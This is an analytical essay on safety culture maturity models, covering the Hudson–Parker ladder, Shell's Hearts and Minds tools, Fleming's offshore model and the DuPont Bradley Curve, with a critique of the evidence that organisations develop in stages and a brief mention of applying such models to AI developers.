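# Safety culture maturity models: staged development, the evidence for it, and its application to AI developers

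## What a safety culture maturity model claims

A safety culture maturity model describes ordered stages in how organisations treat safety and places each organisation at one of them. At the lowest stage, managers regard safety as a nuisance and worry mainly about the regulator. At the highest, safety is part of how everyone does the job. Companies use the models to judge where they stand and choose what to change next. Goncalves Filho and Waterson's *Maturity Models and Safety Culture* reviewed 41 publications on them and found steady growth since 2000, particularly in construction, oil and gas, and healthcare.

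The stages differ most visibly in how organisations respond to bad news. Suppose a fitter at each of two chemical plants is sent to work on one of two identical valves, starts to open the wrong one, notices, stops and reports the near miss. At the first plant, the supervisor issues a written warning, and the next person to make the same slip keeps quiet about it. At the second, an engineer repaints the valves, changes one of the handles and rewrites the job sheet. Neither plant has an injury to record, so their accident statistics for the month are identical, but only managers at the second plant are likely to hear about the next slip.

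In *Getting information flow*, the sociologist Ron Westrum (2016) describes a near miss between American helicopters and fighter jets over Iraq in 1992. People from the Army and the Air Force talked about it in a bar that the two services shared, but nobody reported it. In 1994, a similar encounter over northern Iraq ended with two Black Hawk helicopters shot down and 26 people dead. The case is good evidence that failing to report a near miss can have deadly consequences, but not that organisations develop in stages.

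### Where the term came from

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The group used the term again in a 1988 statement of safety principles, but had still not settled what it meant or how to assess it. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear plant safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants. The agency's 2016 definition, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, is broader, covering protection and safety in general without mentioning nuclear plants.

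This definition identifies a safety culture by its effect, which is that safety issues get the attention they deserve. It leaves open what an assessor should look at. The advisory group conceded that attitudes are intangible, so it proposed to judge them by the tangible signs they produce, such as how a plant handles training or audits. It also expected every operator to answer its account of good practice with "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of questions for self-examination.

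Other bodies soon wrote their own definitions. In 1991 the Confederation of British Industry emphasised the ideas and beliefs about risk, accidents and ill health that all members of an organisation share. In 1993 a British nuclear advisory committee added competencies and patterns of behaviour. As late as 2025, *Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health*, by Curti, Gallo and colleagues, found no consensus on a definition. Maturity models mostly use the term broadly, to mean the shared values, beliefs and working practices that determine how an organisation treats safety.

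Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what staff say about safety at a given moment, usually in answer to a questionnaire. Glendon and Stanton, in *Perspectives on safety culture*, describe a climate survey as a snapshot of selected aspects of the culture, whose deepest values probably have to be studied with slower, more ethnographic methods.

### A quality grid and a typology

Goncalves Filho and Waterson trace the staged models of safety culture to two sources, neither of them a theory of accidents. One is the Quality Management Maturity Grid, which Philip Crosby published in 1979 in *Quality is Free*, a book for managers about defects and their cost. Crosby held that companies pass through five stages as they improve quality: uncertainty, awakening, enlightenment, wisdom and certainty. Management starts with no grasp of quality as a management tool and ends up treating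 quality management as an essential part of running the company.

The grid's columns are the stages, and its rows are six categories: how management understands quality, where quality sits in the organisation, how people handle problems, what quality costs as a percentage of sales, what improvement work is under way, and how managers sum up the company's quality problems. Each cell describes a company at that stage in that category. An assessor picks the description that fits best in each row, so a company can be at a later stage in one category than in another. Most later safety models also stage several dimensions of safety culture separately. According to IBM's *A Brief History of the CMM*, the engineer Watts Humphrey adopted the grid at IBM and in 1986 moved to the Software Engineering Institute, which turned it into the capability maturity models used in software.

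The other root is Westrum's typology of organisations, which dates from around 1990. Westrum defines good information flow as getting information from the people who have it to the people who need it. In Westrum's account, an organisation's culture shapes that flow, and there are three types of culture. Pathological cultures centre on power, bureaucratic ones on rules and departmental turf, and generative ones on the mission. The table below paraphrases the version in *Safety Culture*, which the psychologist Patrick Hudson presented at a workshop in Siena in December 1999.

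| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | People hide it | People may ignore it | People actively seek it |
| Those who bring bad news | Managers "shoot" them | Managers tolerate them | Managers train them |
| Responsibility | People shirk it | Each department keeps to its own | People share it |
| Links between departments | Managers discourage them | Managers allow but discourage them | Managers reward them |
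| Failure | People cover it up | The response is just and merciful | It leads to an enquiry |
| New ideas | Managers crush them | They create problems | Managers welcome them |

The plant that issued the written warning fits the pathological column, and the plant that changed its valves fits the generative one. A bureaucratic plant would probably have thanked the fitter and filed the form without changing the valves.

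### From sorting to ranking

Westrum's three types, as the table sets them out, are closer to a set of categories, like blood groups, than to a sequence of stages, like those of cancer. A cancer stage has a place in an order, carries a prognosis and affects the choice of treatment, while patients do not move between blood groups A and B, and neither group is an improvement on the other. The names of Westrum's types do imply that some are better than others, but nothing in the table implies that a pathological organisation must become bureaucratic before it can become generative.

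The Siena paper puts the types in order. Hudson describes a "natural and evolutionary progression of cultures" that ends in a true safety culture, and credits Westrum with first laying it out in 1991. Hudson renamed the bureaucratic type "calculative" and added two stages, reactive and proactive, producing the five-stage ladder that most later models copy or adapt. A manager can use this order to judge which of two sites is better, which is likely to have fewer accidents, and what the worse one should become next. Each of these judgments needs its own evidence because none follows from the typology.

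Developmental psychologists have already had this argument about Piaget's stages of childhood thinking. Charles Brainerd's *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory* distinguishes three uses of the word "stage": as a metaphor, as a description of behaviour that changes with age, and as an explanation of that change. The third is the most demanding, because the theorist has to name the causes of the change and give a way of measuring them separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Safety models can easily fail this test. If an assessor classes a company as pathological because its managers bury incident reports, that classification cannot explain why they bury them.

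The popularity of staged models is weak evidence that the stages exist. *A Terminal Assessment of Stages Theory* (Levie and Lichtenstein, 2009) analysed all 104 stage models of business growth that its search found in the management literature from 1962 to 2006. The models disagreed on basic concepts, and the review found no empirical confirmation that businesses grow in stages. This proves nothing about safety, but it does show that a field can produce stage models for forty years without establishing that the stages exist.

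### Four claims

A staged model of safety culture can make four claims. Hudson's paper, one of the earliest full statements of such a model, contains at least three of them.

The *measurement claim* is that assessors can identify an organisation's stage reliably. Hudson published a detailed grid of descriptions for oil and gas companies and called it a "reliable discrimination test", but gave no figures on how often different raters agreed. A measuring tool is reliable if it gives the same result when someone uses it again or someone else uses it. For example, two assessors who visit the same refinery independently would both rate it "calculative". A tool is valid if it measures what its makers intend it to measure. If staff answer a safety questionnaire mainly according to how much they like the new plant manager, the scores may be steady without measuring safety. Glendon and Stanton accept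 validated questionnaires as measures of climate but consider them inadequate for culture as a whole, so a model that infers a stage from a survey alone has a validity problem. Goncalves Filho and Waterson found that most studies of maturity models made little attempt to check reliability or validity, and the later review by Curti and colleagues still lists the missing checks among the main gaps.

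The *outcome claim* is that organisations at higher stages have fewer accidents. Hudson drew a diagram in which safety performance improves from pathological through calculative to generative, but gave no accident figures for companies at the different stages. To test the claim, the stages must be defined without reference to results. Crosby's grid has the cost of quality as one of its rows, so a company with high costs would score low on that row by definition. Similarly, if a safety model treated a low injury rate as a mark of maturity, finding fewer injuries at higher stages would not support the claim.

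A model's claims also depend on which accidents it covers. Personal safety means protecting individual workers from injuries such as falls and cuts, for example with a handrail on a staircase. Process safety means preventing rare major accidents such as explosions and toxic releases, for example with a relief valve on a pressure vessel. The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) treats safety culture as applying to both personal and nuclear safety, on the ground that common beliefs and attitudes affect both. This assumption may be right, but the history of the ladder gives some reason to doubt that one set of descriptions covers both. *Safety Culture Stories* (Hudson and Hudson, 2021) reports that the ladder's dimensions did not include process safety until a later revision.

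This distinction affects what studies can measure, because falls and cuts are common enough to count but major explosions are rare. Suppose a company runs 100 sites, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a major explosion in any year. The company should expect an average of one explosion a decade, and has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a decade without any. If a better culture halved the risk, that chance would rise to about 61 per cent. A decade without an explosion is therefore weak evidence of improvement, even when the improvement is large. For this reason, studies of the outcome claim tend to rely on minor injuries, and their results extend to explosions only if the two kinds of safety improve together.

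The *progression claim* is that organisations can move up the stages and that they pass through them in order. Hudson wrote of the calculative stage as one that "I feel can not be circumvented". The argument is that a proactive company uses systems, such as formal risk assessment, that a company builds during its calculative stage, so a reactive company has to build them first. This is reasonable, and Hudson hedged it ("it appears logical, at least"), but it shows only that the systems must exist before the proactive stage. A new owner might install them and change how managers treat bad news in the same year, and the company would then skip the calculative stage. The IAEA's 1998 report, which has its own three stages, is looser still, allowing that an organisation may show any combination of the characteristics of all three at any time. If such mixtures are common, it is hard to say what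 passing through the stages in order would look like.

The *transfer claim* is that stages developed in one industry fit another. People often assume this without argument when they use a model in a new industry. Hudson developed his detailed descriptions with oil and gas companies. Westrum's types came from aviation, healthcare and similar high-risk fields, and are now used in software development. DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, a guide from a research programme on how software teams perform, presents them as a way to think about information flow. Applying stages to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, relies on the same claim. Some of the descriptions should transfer well, since any organisation can punish people who bring bad news. Others depend on a workforce exposed to physical danger, or on decades of accident records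 to learn from.

### Why one claim can hold without the others

Almost any combination of the four claims can be true while the rest are false. Suppose an inspector ranked companies by the number of pages in their safety manuals. The ranking would be reliable, because any two inspectors would count the same pages, but it might have no relation to accidents. Or suppose that generative organisations do have fewer accidents, but only because companies with modern equipment and patient owners tend to have both good communication and good safety records. The outcome claim would then be true, but a company that moved up the stages without replacing its equipment might not reduce its accident rate.

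A model may also be useful when there is no true order behind its stages. The CAUL OER Collective's teaching video *Moving up the Culture Ladder* presents the ladder as a roadmap that helps an organisation decide where it is and where it wants to go. Hudson and Hudson describe a scoring change that suits this purpose. Respondents now mark both the culture they have and the culture they aspire to, partly because people had overestimated the culture they had. If a refinery's managers place it at proactive and its night shift places it at reactive, the difference is worth discussing, even if organisations never climb the stages in sequence. But the refinery cannot, on that basis, report its stage to a regulator as though it were a measurement.

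The claims can't be tested entirely separately. Researchers must be able to identify an organisation's stage before they can test whether higher stages are safer or whether organisations climb in order, so rating errors affect both tests. On average, random error in a rating multiplies its correlation with any outcome by the square root of the rating's reliability. If only half the variation in stage ratings reflects real differences between organisations, a true correlation of −0.6 between stage and accident rate will show up as about −0.42, which a study of twenty or so sites could easily fail to detect. A null result from a poor instrument is therefore weak evidence against the claim that higher stages are safer. A positive result needs checking too, because assessors who know a site's accident record may let it influence the rating.

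## The Hudson–Parker ladder and Shell's Hearts and Minds programme

In the early 1980s, Shell's injury rate was no better than the oil industry's average. Over the next fifteen years it fell a long way, as Shell improved its equipment and wrote formal systems for managing hazards. By the late 1990s, according to Hudson's *Implementing a safety culture in a major multi-national* (2007), the improvement had levelled off. Hudson and his colleagues, including the psychologist Dianne Parker, believed that a better culture would reduce injuries further. They developed the five-stage ladder to describe how mature a company's safety culture was, and the Hearts and Minds programme to help it advance.

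### What the management systems left undone

According to Hudson's *Safety Management and Safety Culture*, people in the oil business saw it until the mid-1980s as dangerous work for hard men who took risks. Shell then borrowed from the chemical company DuPont to draw up eleven principles of "Enhanced Safety Management", including committed leaders, competent safety advisers and proper accident investigations. Shell's rate of lost-time injuries (those that keep someone off work) fell sharply in 1986. But the principles were only a list of sensible things to do, and managers could not tell from it how to carry them out or whether anything was missing.

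The next improvement followed the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, when an explosion and fire on a North Sea platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry asked operators to show that they had a systematic way of managing safety and that it worked. Under Shell's four-step system, staff listed an operation's hazards (from gas releases to hippopotamus attacks), judged which ones mattered, put controls on those, and planned what to do if the controls failed. Some people involved argued that the last step was unnecessary because a well-managed hazard would never get out of control. Hudson thought this view dangerous at the time and later saw it as a mark of a calculative culture at best. People who held it trusted the system so much that they had stopped considering how it might fail.

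The main argument for the ladder is that staff can operate a management system mechanically, filling in each form correctly without looking for hazards that no form covers. Managers learn of those hazards only if someone notices them and is willing to report them. Hudson therefore draws the ladder with people trusting one another more and becoming better informed from bottom to top. The two depend on each other, since people report bad news when they trust managers to use it well. Trust should also save money. Hudson argues that much of the checking and paperwork in less mature companies makes up for a lack of trust, so more mature companies need less of both.

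The history fits this argument, but Hudson cautions that the injury curves allow only an inference about the effect of management systems, not a proof. At one company, a considerable part of the fall in lost-time injuries came from moving injured workers to restricted duties, so their injuries no longer counted as lost time. The real improvement before the plateau may therefore have been smaller than the curve suggests.

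### Twenty-six executives and eighteen dimensions

The grid that Hudson presented at Siena in 1999 had five broad rows, with headings such as communication and working behaviour. Parker, Matthew Lawrie and Hudson replaced it with a more detailed one in *A framework for understanding the development of organisational safety culture* (2006). They built it from interviews with 26 experienced oil and gas executives, who described how organisations at each of the five stages would behave on 18 dimensions, including accident investigation, the treatment of contractors and the balance between safety and profit.

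Executives were a sensible choice for this job because they had seen many sites, some good and some bad, and could say what a poor audit looks like in practice. The descriptions therefore deal with things that managers and crews recognise, such as who attends a meeting or what happens to a report. People have much less to argue over in a safety survey where they rate their agreement with general statements about commitment.

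The interviews could not show that there are five stages, because the researchers began with those stages already defined. An experienced executive can give a plausible description of how a reactive company treats its contractors whether or not reactive companies form a real group. The interviews also could not show that a company that is reactive about contractors is usually reactive about audits. Testing that would require observing many companies on all 18 dimensions. The descriptions also came from senior executives, and a night-shift operator might have drawn the line between calculative and proactive somewhere else. A companion study, *Investigating employee perceptions of a framework of safety culture maturity* (Hudson, Parker and Lawrie, 2006), examined how employees saw the framework.

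### The five stages

At the *pathological* stage, people care about safety only to avoid being caught by the regulator. Even well-meaning employees can behave this way. The Energy Institute's *What is safety culture?* assumes that people come to work to do a good job, and describes what that means at each company. At a pathological company, it means hiding safety concerns and keeping production going, even if that takes shortcuts.

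At the *reactive* stage, managers take safety seriously only after something has gone wrong. They blame accidents on the failings of individual workers and are frustrated that the workforce won't do as it is told. In Hudson's 1999 grid, a reactive company rewrites its procedures to prevent a repeat of its last accident, and its housekeeping improves when an inspector is due.

The *calculative* company has systems, and its staff collect a lot of data, carry out many audits, and use risk calculations and cost-benefit analysis to justify what they spend on safety. The company sees doing a good job as following all the rules, even those that are hard to follow and lead people into mistakes. It may have an impressive safety record, but it is typically overconfident. Managers believe that the company is doing well despite signs to the contrary, and can't admit that a solution may not work the first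 time.

*Proactive* managers try to anticipate accidents instead of studying past ones. They find time and money for improvements before anyone gets hurt, and line managers start to take over work from safety specialists. But in Hudson's grid, supervisors at this stage are still obsessed with safety statistics, and putting safety ahead of production leaves people with incompatible goals.

At the *generative* stage, safety is part of how everyone does the job. The workforce writes the procedures, and a small safety department advises managers on strategy. People maintain what Hudson calls "chronic unease", meaning they do not take a long run without accidents as a sign that the next month will be safe. Hudson equates this stage with the high-reliability organisations that Berkeley researchers studied, which run hazardous operations, such as aircraft carriers, with very few serious accidents.

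The table uses communication, one dimension of the 1999 grid, as an example. For each stage, it gives the motto from Hudson's drawing of the ladder and a paraphrase of the grid's entry on communication.

| Stage | Motto | How news about safety travels |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | "Who cares as long as we're not caught" | Nobody is informed and nobody asks. The company collects only the data that the law requires. |
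| Reactive | "Safety is important, we do a lot every time we have an accident" | Managers demand figures on failures. Staff compile many statistics that nobody understands. |
| Calculative | "We have systems in place to manage all hazards" | Graphs and statistics are plentiful, but there is no follow-up. Workers report failures upwards and hear little back. |
| Proactive | "We work on the problems that we still find" | Managers go out and ask. Workers want enough detail to understand why accidents happen. |
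| Generative | "Safety is how we do business round here" | Managers and workers talk as partners. Safety comes up in ordinary meetings, so nobody needs special ones. |

What happens after the fitter starts to open the wrong valve depends on the plant's level. At a pathological plant, the fitter tells nobody. At a reactive plant, managers become interested in the valves once someone has opened the wrong one and been burned. At a calculative plant, the fitter fills in a near-miss form, and the event becomes a point on a graph in the monthly report. At a proactive plant, a supervisor comes to look at the valves and later tells the fitter what has changed. At a generative plant, fitters on other units hear about it and ask for the details because they have similar valves.

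The stages are less clearly ordered in other rows. The row on working behaviour describes whether managers know about the hazards and whether they care. Pathological managers do neither, and managers at the top two stages do both. Reactive managers know but do not always care, while calculative managers care but do not always know. A company that moves from reactive to calculative therefore gains managers who care but may lose some knowledge of the hazards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each stage builds on the one below. The generative column is also inconsistent about the priority of safety, which comes first in the communication row but is equal to production in the row on organisational behaviour. An assessor who asked a plant manager which matters more would not know which answer to count as generative.

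### Getting people to want the change

Hudson took the method for moving up the ladder from research on addiction by the psychologists James Prochaska and Carlo DiClemente, who had described how people give up smoking, alcohol or overeating. At first a smoker sees no need to change. Later the smoker accepts that stopping is possible and prepares for it, for instance by no longer keeping cigarettes in the house. The smoker then stops and has to keep from starting again. In this model, someone who has become aware of the problem may relapse but cannot go back to being unaware of it. The help a person needs depends on the stage they have reached, so advice on coping with withdrawal is little use to a smoker who sees no reason to stop.

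Hudson expanded these five phases into 14 steps for organisations:

- **Awareness (six steps).** People learn that there is a better way of working, come to want it, believe that it makes sense for them, believe that they can achieve it, hear about others who have succeeded, and form their own picture of the result.
- **Planning (three steps).** They write their own plan, choose measures of progress and commit themselves to it.
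- **Action (three steps).** They carry out the plan, review how it is going and correct it.
- **Maintenance (two steps).** Managers review progress at fixed intervals and check whether people have really taken on the new values and beliefs.

Nine of the 14 steps come before anyone does anything differently. Hudson thought companies usually rushed or skipped these. Head office or consultants would write the plan and hand it to the workforce. Hudson called this "push" and wanted to replace it with "pull", where people ask for the change because they can see what it would do for them. A company would have to repeat the whole cycle for each move up the ladder, since the goal is different each time.

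The Hearts and Minds tools fit this theory. They are exercises of about an hour that supervisors run with their own crews, without needing an outside expert. In one exercise, a crew might discuss which procedures people break and why, then agree on something to change. Because the supervisor leads the discussion and the crew comes up with the answer, both have some stake in what follows.

The addiction model is limited because a smoker can stop by deciding to, whereas a crew that decides to work more safely still has a manager who sets its deadlines. Hudson argued that strong managers may overcome a problem that lies with the workforce, but that if the problem lies with the managers "there is little hope", because they will impose the old ways on even the most proactive workforce. The programme therefore included upward appraisal, in which staff rate their manager's behaviour on safety. A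 manager who claims always to put safety first can then compare that claim with what the staff have seen.

The number of appraisals and exercises a company completes does not measure their effect on safety, because a manager may read a poor appraisal and change nothing, and a crew may agree on a change and never make it. Showing an effect would require accident or hazard records, ideally from sites that used the tools and similar sites that did not.

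### Why Hudson thought a company could not skip a stage

In the Siena paper, Hudson argued that a proactive company needs the systems it built at the calculative stage. The 2007 paper applies the argument to skills, which an organisation learns at each stage and needs at the next. This version is stronger because people have to learn skills, whereas a company can buy a system. To find hazards before they cause harm, for example, staff must be able to tell important hazards from trivial ones, which they learn partly by investigating accidents and recording what they find. If managers buy software for predicting accidents before anyone can write a decent incident report, the software will have no useful data to work with.

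Hudson also concluded that consultants can help a company only as far as the calculative stage. The earlier paper gives a good reason for this, which is that calculative organisations are much alike whatever work they do, while each generative organisation arranges itself around its own tasks. A consultant can install much the same audit system at one refinery after another, but a generative refinery has no standard design, and outsiders can't supply the trust between its managers and crews.

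Hudson thinks regulators help companies reach the calculative stage by threatening those that don't care about safety and requiring the rest to adopt management systems. After that, in his view, regulators get in the way, because the law requires specialist safety staff and large management systems, and a company moving towards the generative stage may want less of both. He proposed that regulators audit the culture of advanced companies instead of their detailed activities, and reported that some already inspected such companies less often. But if a regulator mistakes a calculative company with good presenters for a generative one, it will cut inspections at a site that still needs them.

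The skills argument is plausible, but it has the same gap as the argument about systems. A company can acquire skills without spending time at the stage that teaches them, since people bring skills with them when they change jobs. Hudson reports that Shell found it hard to define a safety management system for an existing business but easy to set up a new business with one. For new ventures, Shell defined the safety system first and then built the other business processes around it, so those ventures had calculative systems from the start, with no pathological or reactive period of their own. As a defender of the ladder could point out, they seem to have benefited from what Shell had learned in the earlier stages. But if that experience can be passed on, a company can also get past a stage by hiring people who have been through it elsewhere.

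In 1999, Hudson hedged the claim that an organisation must go through all the other stages before it can reach the generative stage. Some of those who adopted the ladder now state it without qualification. *Creating a culture of safety*, the British government's guidance for the shipping industry, does so and offers no evidence for the claim.

### The tools today

Shell released the tools through the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, which still publishes them. The best known is a booklet that contains the grid. The institute's *Understanding your HSE culture* (HSE stands for health, safety and environment) explains how to use it. Up to 20 people from different parts of an organisation meet in a workshop, and each picks the descriptions that best match how the organisation behaves. The facilitator shows them the combined results, and they discuss where the problems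 are and what to do about them. The institute calls the booklet a tool for measuring culture, but also says the workshop's essential purpose is to turn general issues into specific ones. That purpose is easier to achieve than measurement because it does not depend on an accurate score.

The fifth version of the booklet has 18 dimensions and has been in use largely unchanged since 2004. The sixth, from 2018, has 23. The institute added questions on operational safety, maintenance and barriers, which are the physical and procedural safeguards that stop a hazard from causing harm. It also rewrote many of the older descriptions, especially for the higher stages, to reflect how hard it is to become generative. These changes complicate comparisons over time. If a company rated itself generative with the old booklet and proactive with the new one, its culture may have declined, or the lower rating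 may only reflect the stricter descriptions.

The rest of the method has kept its original structure. The Energy Institute's *How to improve safety culture* lists nine main tools and recommends finding "champions", committed people whose example makes others want to join in. It warns companies against announcing a culture change programme in a way that makes people feel forced into it. It suggests setting specific goals, such as more incident reports or fewer road accidents, and repeating the culture exercise every one or two years. It also notes that a fall in reported incidents may only mean that people have stopped reporting them. In a milder form of the skills argument, it says that a company without a safety management system may not be ready to work on its culture.

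The Energy Institute's *Hearts and Minds safety culture toolkit* reports that the tool "Managing rule breaking" is now called "Making compliance easier". Users of the new version consider which procedures cause mistakes and violations, and how to improve them. On the ladder, this is a move up from the reactive stage, where managers see the worker as the problem. The Energy Institute sells the main booklets and uses the income to develop the toolkit, although *Why is organisational culture important?*, a web page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes the toolkit as freely available.

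The oil industry also tried to match safety tools to stages. In 2010 IOGP, the international association of oil and gas producers, published *A guide to selecting appropriate tools to improve HSE culture*, which identified the tools that suit a company at each cultural level and warned that some could be counter-productive in the wrong culture. This is plausible, because at a company that punishes people for bad news, workers could use a scheme for reporting one another's unsafe acts to settle scores. IOGP has since withdrawn the guide.

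### Fleming's offshore model

While Hudson's group was working with Shell, the psychologist Mark Fleming developed another five-stage model for the British offshore industry, funded by the Health and Safety Executive and oil companies. In *Towards a Mature Safety Culture*, Lardner, Fleming and Joyner (2001) describe the problem that prompted it. The same programme for improving safety behaviour would succeed at one site and fail at a technically similar site in the same company. They explained this by saying that the sites differed in maturity, and that a technique fails when it does not suit a site's maturity. They compared this to raising children, since an infant needs different help from a young adult. Their explanation is reasonable, but so are others, since the site where the programme failed might have had a worse supervisor or just been through redundancies.

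Fleming took staged maturity from software engineering, not from Westrum, and called the stages emerging, managing, involving, cooperating and continually improving. To reach the next stage, an emerging organisation needs to develop its managers' commitment. A managing one needs to realise how important frontline staff are and develop their sense of personal responsibility. An involving one has to engage all its staff, and a cooperating one has to become consistent and fight complacency. The model covers ten elements, including visible management commitment, trust between managers and frontline staff, and the balance between productivity and safety. Like Hudson, Fleming advised organisations not to skip a stage. According to the *Safety Culture ToolKit* from RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, this is because managers must develop their own commitment and see why they need frontline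 staff before they can involve them.

The two models differ most in where they begin. Fleming set three conditions for using his model: the company must have an adequate safety management system, technical failures must not be causing most of its accidents, and it must comply with health and safety law. Hudson's pathological company, which ignores the law when it can, would fail the third condition and probably the first. A company at Fleming's lowest stage therefore already obeys the law and has an adequate safety management system, so "stage two" means different things in the two models. The conditions are also useful advice. For example, if corroded pipes are causing most of a plant's accidents, its managers should replace the pipes before they try to improve its safety culture.

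The first trial was in late 2000 at BP's oil terminal at Dalmeny, near Edinburgh. About 75 people, three-quarters of the workforce, attended two-hour workshops in their occupational groups. Participants rated most elements at the involving stage and moving towards cooperating, but the craft and marine teams gave lower ratings than the others. Three months later the staff had set up their own near-miss reporting system, which was receiving about three reports a day, and had corrected unsafe conditions that had existed for years. This was a real gain for a workforce of about 100, but the trial was short and covered only one site, which already had a relatively strong safety culture. It had no comparison site and no injury figures. The site's manager was one of the paper's three authors, and another worked for the consultancy that owns the model's trademark. The staff had asked for a better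 way to report near misses, which they could have done in any well-run meeting, so the result supports listening to the workforce more than it supports the five stages.

Fleming's model also has a problem that the ladder mostly avoids. Its stage descriptions, as RSSB's *5 levels of safety culture* sets them out, include accident rates. A managing organisation has a rate near its sector's average, an involving one has a low rate that has stopped falling, and a continually improving one has gone years without a recordable accident. Better results at the higher stages would then be partly true by definition, as with the cost row in Crosby's grid. The ladder mainly describes how people behave, so a researcher could in principle place a company on it without first looking at its injury record.

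## The DuPont Bradley Curve

In the 1990s DuPont, the chemical company whose safety principles Shell had borrowed, found that some of its plants recorded many more injuries than others. Its chief executive set up the Discovery Team to find out why. According to *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019), an accident report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the team concluded that the plants with the best records followed DuPont's principles more widely, and that the worst plants had managers who were less committed and more breakdowns in communication. Verlon Bradley, who managed the plant in Beaumont, Texas, worked with the team to turn these findings into a diagram. DuPont's consultants began using it with other companies in 1995.

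Curti and colleagues note that the Bradley Curve is commonly considered the first safety culture maturity model, and Goncalves Filho and Waterson report that Fleming examined it before developing the offshore model. Comparing plants within one company was a sensible start, because shared policies cannot explain why the plants' injury rates differ. But if the team knew which plants had good records when it judged their managers, it may have been quicker to see commitment at those plants.

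### Four reasons to work safely

The diagram plots the injury rate against four stages of safety culture. The line starts high at the first stage and falls almost to zero by the last. At each stage, people have a different reason for working safely. The descriptions below follow DuPont's own, with a roofer's harness as an example.

At the *reactive* stage, people think accidents are mostly bad luck and take no responsibility for preventing them. A roofer at this stage wears a harness if one happens to be nearby. At the *dependent* stage, safety means following someone else's rules, so the roofer clips on when a supervisor is watching. At the *independent* stage, people believe that their own actions make a difference, and the roofer clips on even when working alone. At the *interdependent* stage, people also look after one another. The roofer points out a colleague's loose strap, and the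 colleague tightens it without taking offence.

"Reactive" is the lowest stage on the curve but the second lowest on the Hudson–Parker ladder. The ladder is largely about what managers do with information, while the curve is about why a worker follows a safe practice. DuPont's consultants do give managers a large part in moving a company along the curve. In Occupational Health & Safety's *The ROI of Safety* (2013), they call for "felt leadership", meaning that executives take part in safety meetings and talk to staff about hazards. But the stages themselves describe the workforce, and a manager could read them as a list of ways workers should improve.

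DuPont's descriptions of the stages also include accident rates, which fall at the dependent stage, fall further at the independent stage and approach zero at the interdependent stage. As with Fleming's model, this makes the claim that accident rates fall as culture matures partly true by definition. DuPont needed a measure of culture that did not include the injury rate, and it used a questionnaire.

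### The evidence that DuPont offers

DuPont's injury record is the simplest argument for its methods. The baseline for its 2030 safety goals is 151 recordable injuries and illnesses in 97 million working hours, or 0.31 per 200,000 hours (roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year). James Stewart, a safety researcher and former DuPont employee, sets the threshold for "world class" at 0.7, according to the trade magazine ISHN. More recently, DuPont's *Protect people and the planet* reported the company's safest year on record, with no injuries at 84 per cent of its manufacturing sites.

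The company-wide injury rate is more informative than the share of sites without injuries. At 0.31 injuries per 100 workers a year, a site with 100 workers has about a 73 per cent chance of having none in a given year, so many ordinary sites will report zero. The company-wide rate is still impressive and supports DuPont's safety practices in general. But some of its plants had few injuries before Bradley drew the curve, so the record cannot show that the four stages describe how a plant reaches a low injury rate.

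The survey data are more directly relevant to the stages. A former DuPont executive developed the Safety Perception Survey, which DuPont acquired in 2000. It has 24 multiple-choice questions about leadership, organisational structure, and processes and actions. Since 2007 DuPont has scored the answers against a benchmark drawn from the best and worst sites that had taken the survey. The consultants use this score, called Relative Culture Strength, to place a site on the curve.

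In 2009 DuPont compared these scores with injury rates, using 427,000 responses from more than 1,800 sites in 64 industries and 41 countries. DuPont reports that the study demonstrated a "direct correlation" between the strength of a safety culture and the injury rate. The CSB, drawing on DuPont's 2011 paper *Relative Culture Strength*, reproduces a plot of 169,000 surveys. Higher scores went with lower rates of recordable injuries, in the pattern of the Bradley Curve.

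The database has since grown. A webinar notice in Occupational Health & Safety (2011) reported 620,000 responses from 3,300 sites. DuPont's consulting arm is now an independent firm called dss+, and a dss+ brochure (2025) reports 5.5 million responses from more than 10,000 locations.

None of these accounts gives a correlation coefficient. DuPont's consultants called the correlation "strong" in 2013 but published no number. The number matters because, with 1,800 sites, even a correlation of −0.05 would be statistically significant, although it would account for only 0.25 per cent of the variation in injury rates. A correlation of −0.7 would account for about half. The number of survey responses does not help to establish the strength of the correlation, because injury rates belong to sites, and the 2009 study had only about 1,800 of them to explain.

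Even a strong correlation between survey scores and injury rates would not show that sites pass through the four stages. The survey covers leadership, structure and processes, and produces a single score. If sites with higher scores have fewer injuries, well-managed sites are probably safer. But the same correlation could occur if no plant had ever moved from fear of the supervisor to self-discipline and then to care for colleagues. DuPont also sorts survey results into five categories, from "Fundamentals" to "World Class", rather than into the curve's four stages.

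### Other explanations for the correlation

DuPont concludes from its study that a company can "predictably reduce workforce injuries" by strengthening its culture. This causal conclusion follows only if the data are sound and other explanations for the correlation are weak.

DuPont collected the data while selling consulting services that the results support. The results could still be correct, and few academic researchers could have surveyed 1,800 sites. But outside researchers cannot recalculate the score because its formula is proprietary.

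The surveyed companies supplied the injury rates. DuPont describes internal and outside audits of its own safety data, but those audits do not cover its clients' records. The plot may also leave out many sites, since it uses far fewer surveys than the 2009 study, possibly because only some clients provided usable injury figures. Those clients may keep better records than the rest.

Underreporting could produce the correlation without any difference in safety. Suppose a plant's managers talk constantly about reaching zero injuries. Employees may truthfully answer that their managers are committed to safety, and some may hide a cut hand to avoid spoiling the record. The plant's score would rise and its recorded injury rate would fall. EHS Today's *United Steelworkers* (2005) reports the union's accusation that DuPont's behaviour-based safety programme led workers to underreport injuries. The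 union was in dispute with the company, so its accusation is not strong evidence alone. But the bonus scheme at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, gave workers a clear reason not to report injuries. By 2014, each reported injury cut the group's bonus by 5 per cent, up to a maximum of 50 per cent.

A defender of the curve could answer that underreporting could also weaken the correlation. People at a plant with a good culture may report injuries that workers elsewhere would hide, which would make the good plant look worse. It is hard to know which effect is larger without independent records, such as hospital admissions.

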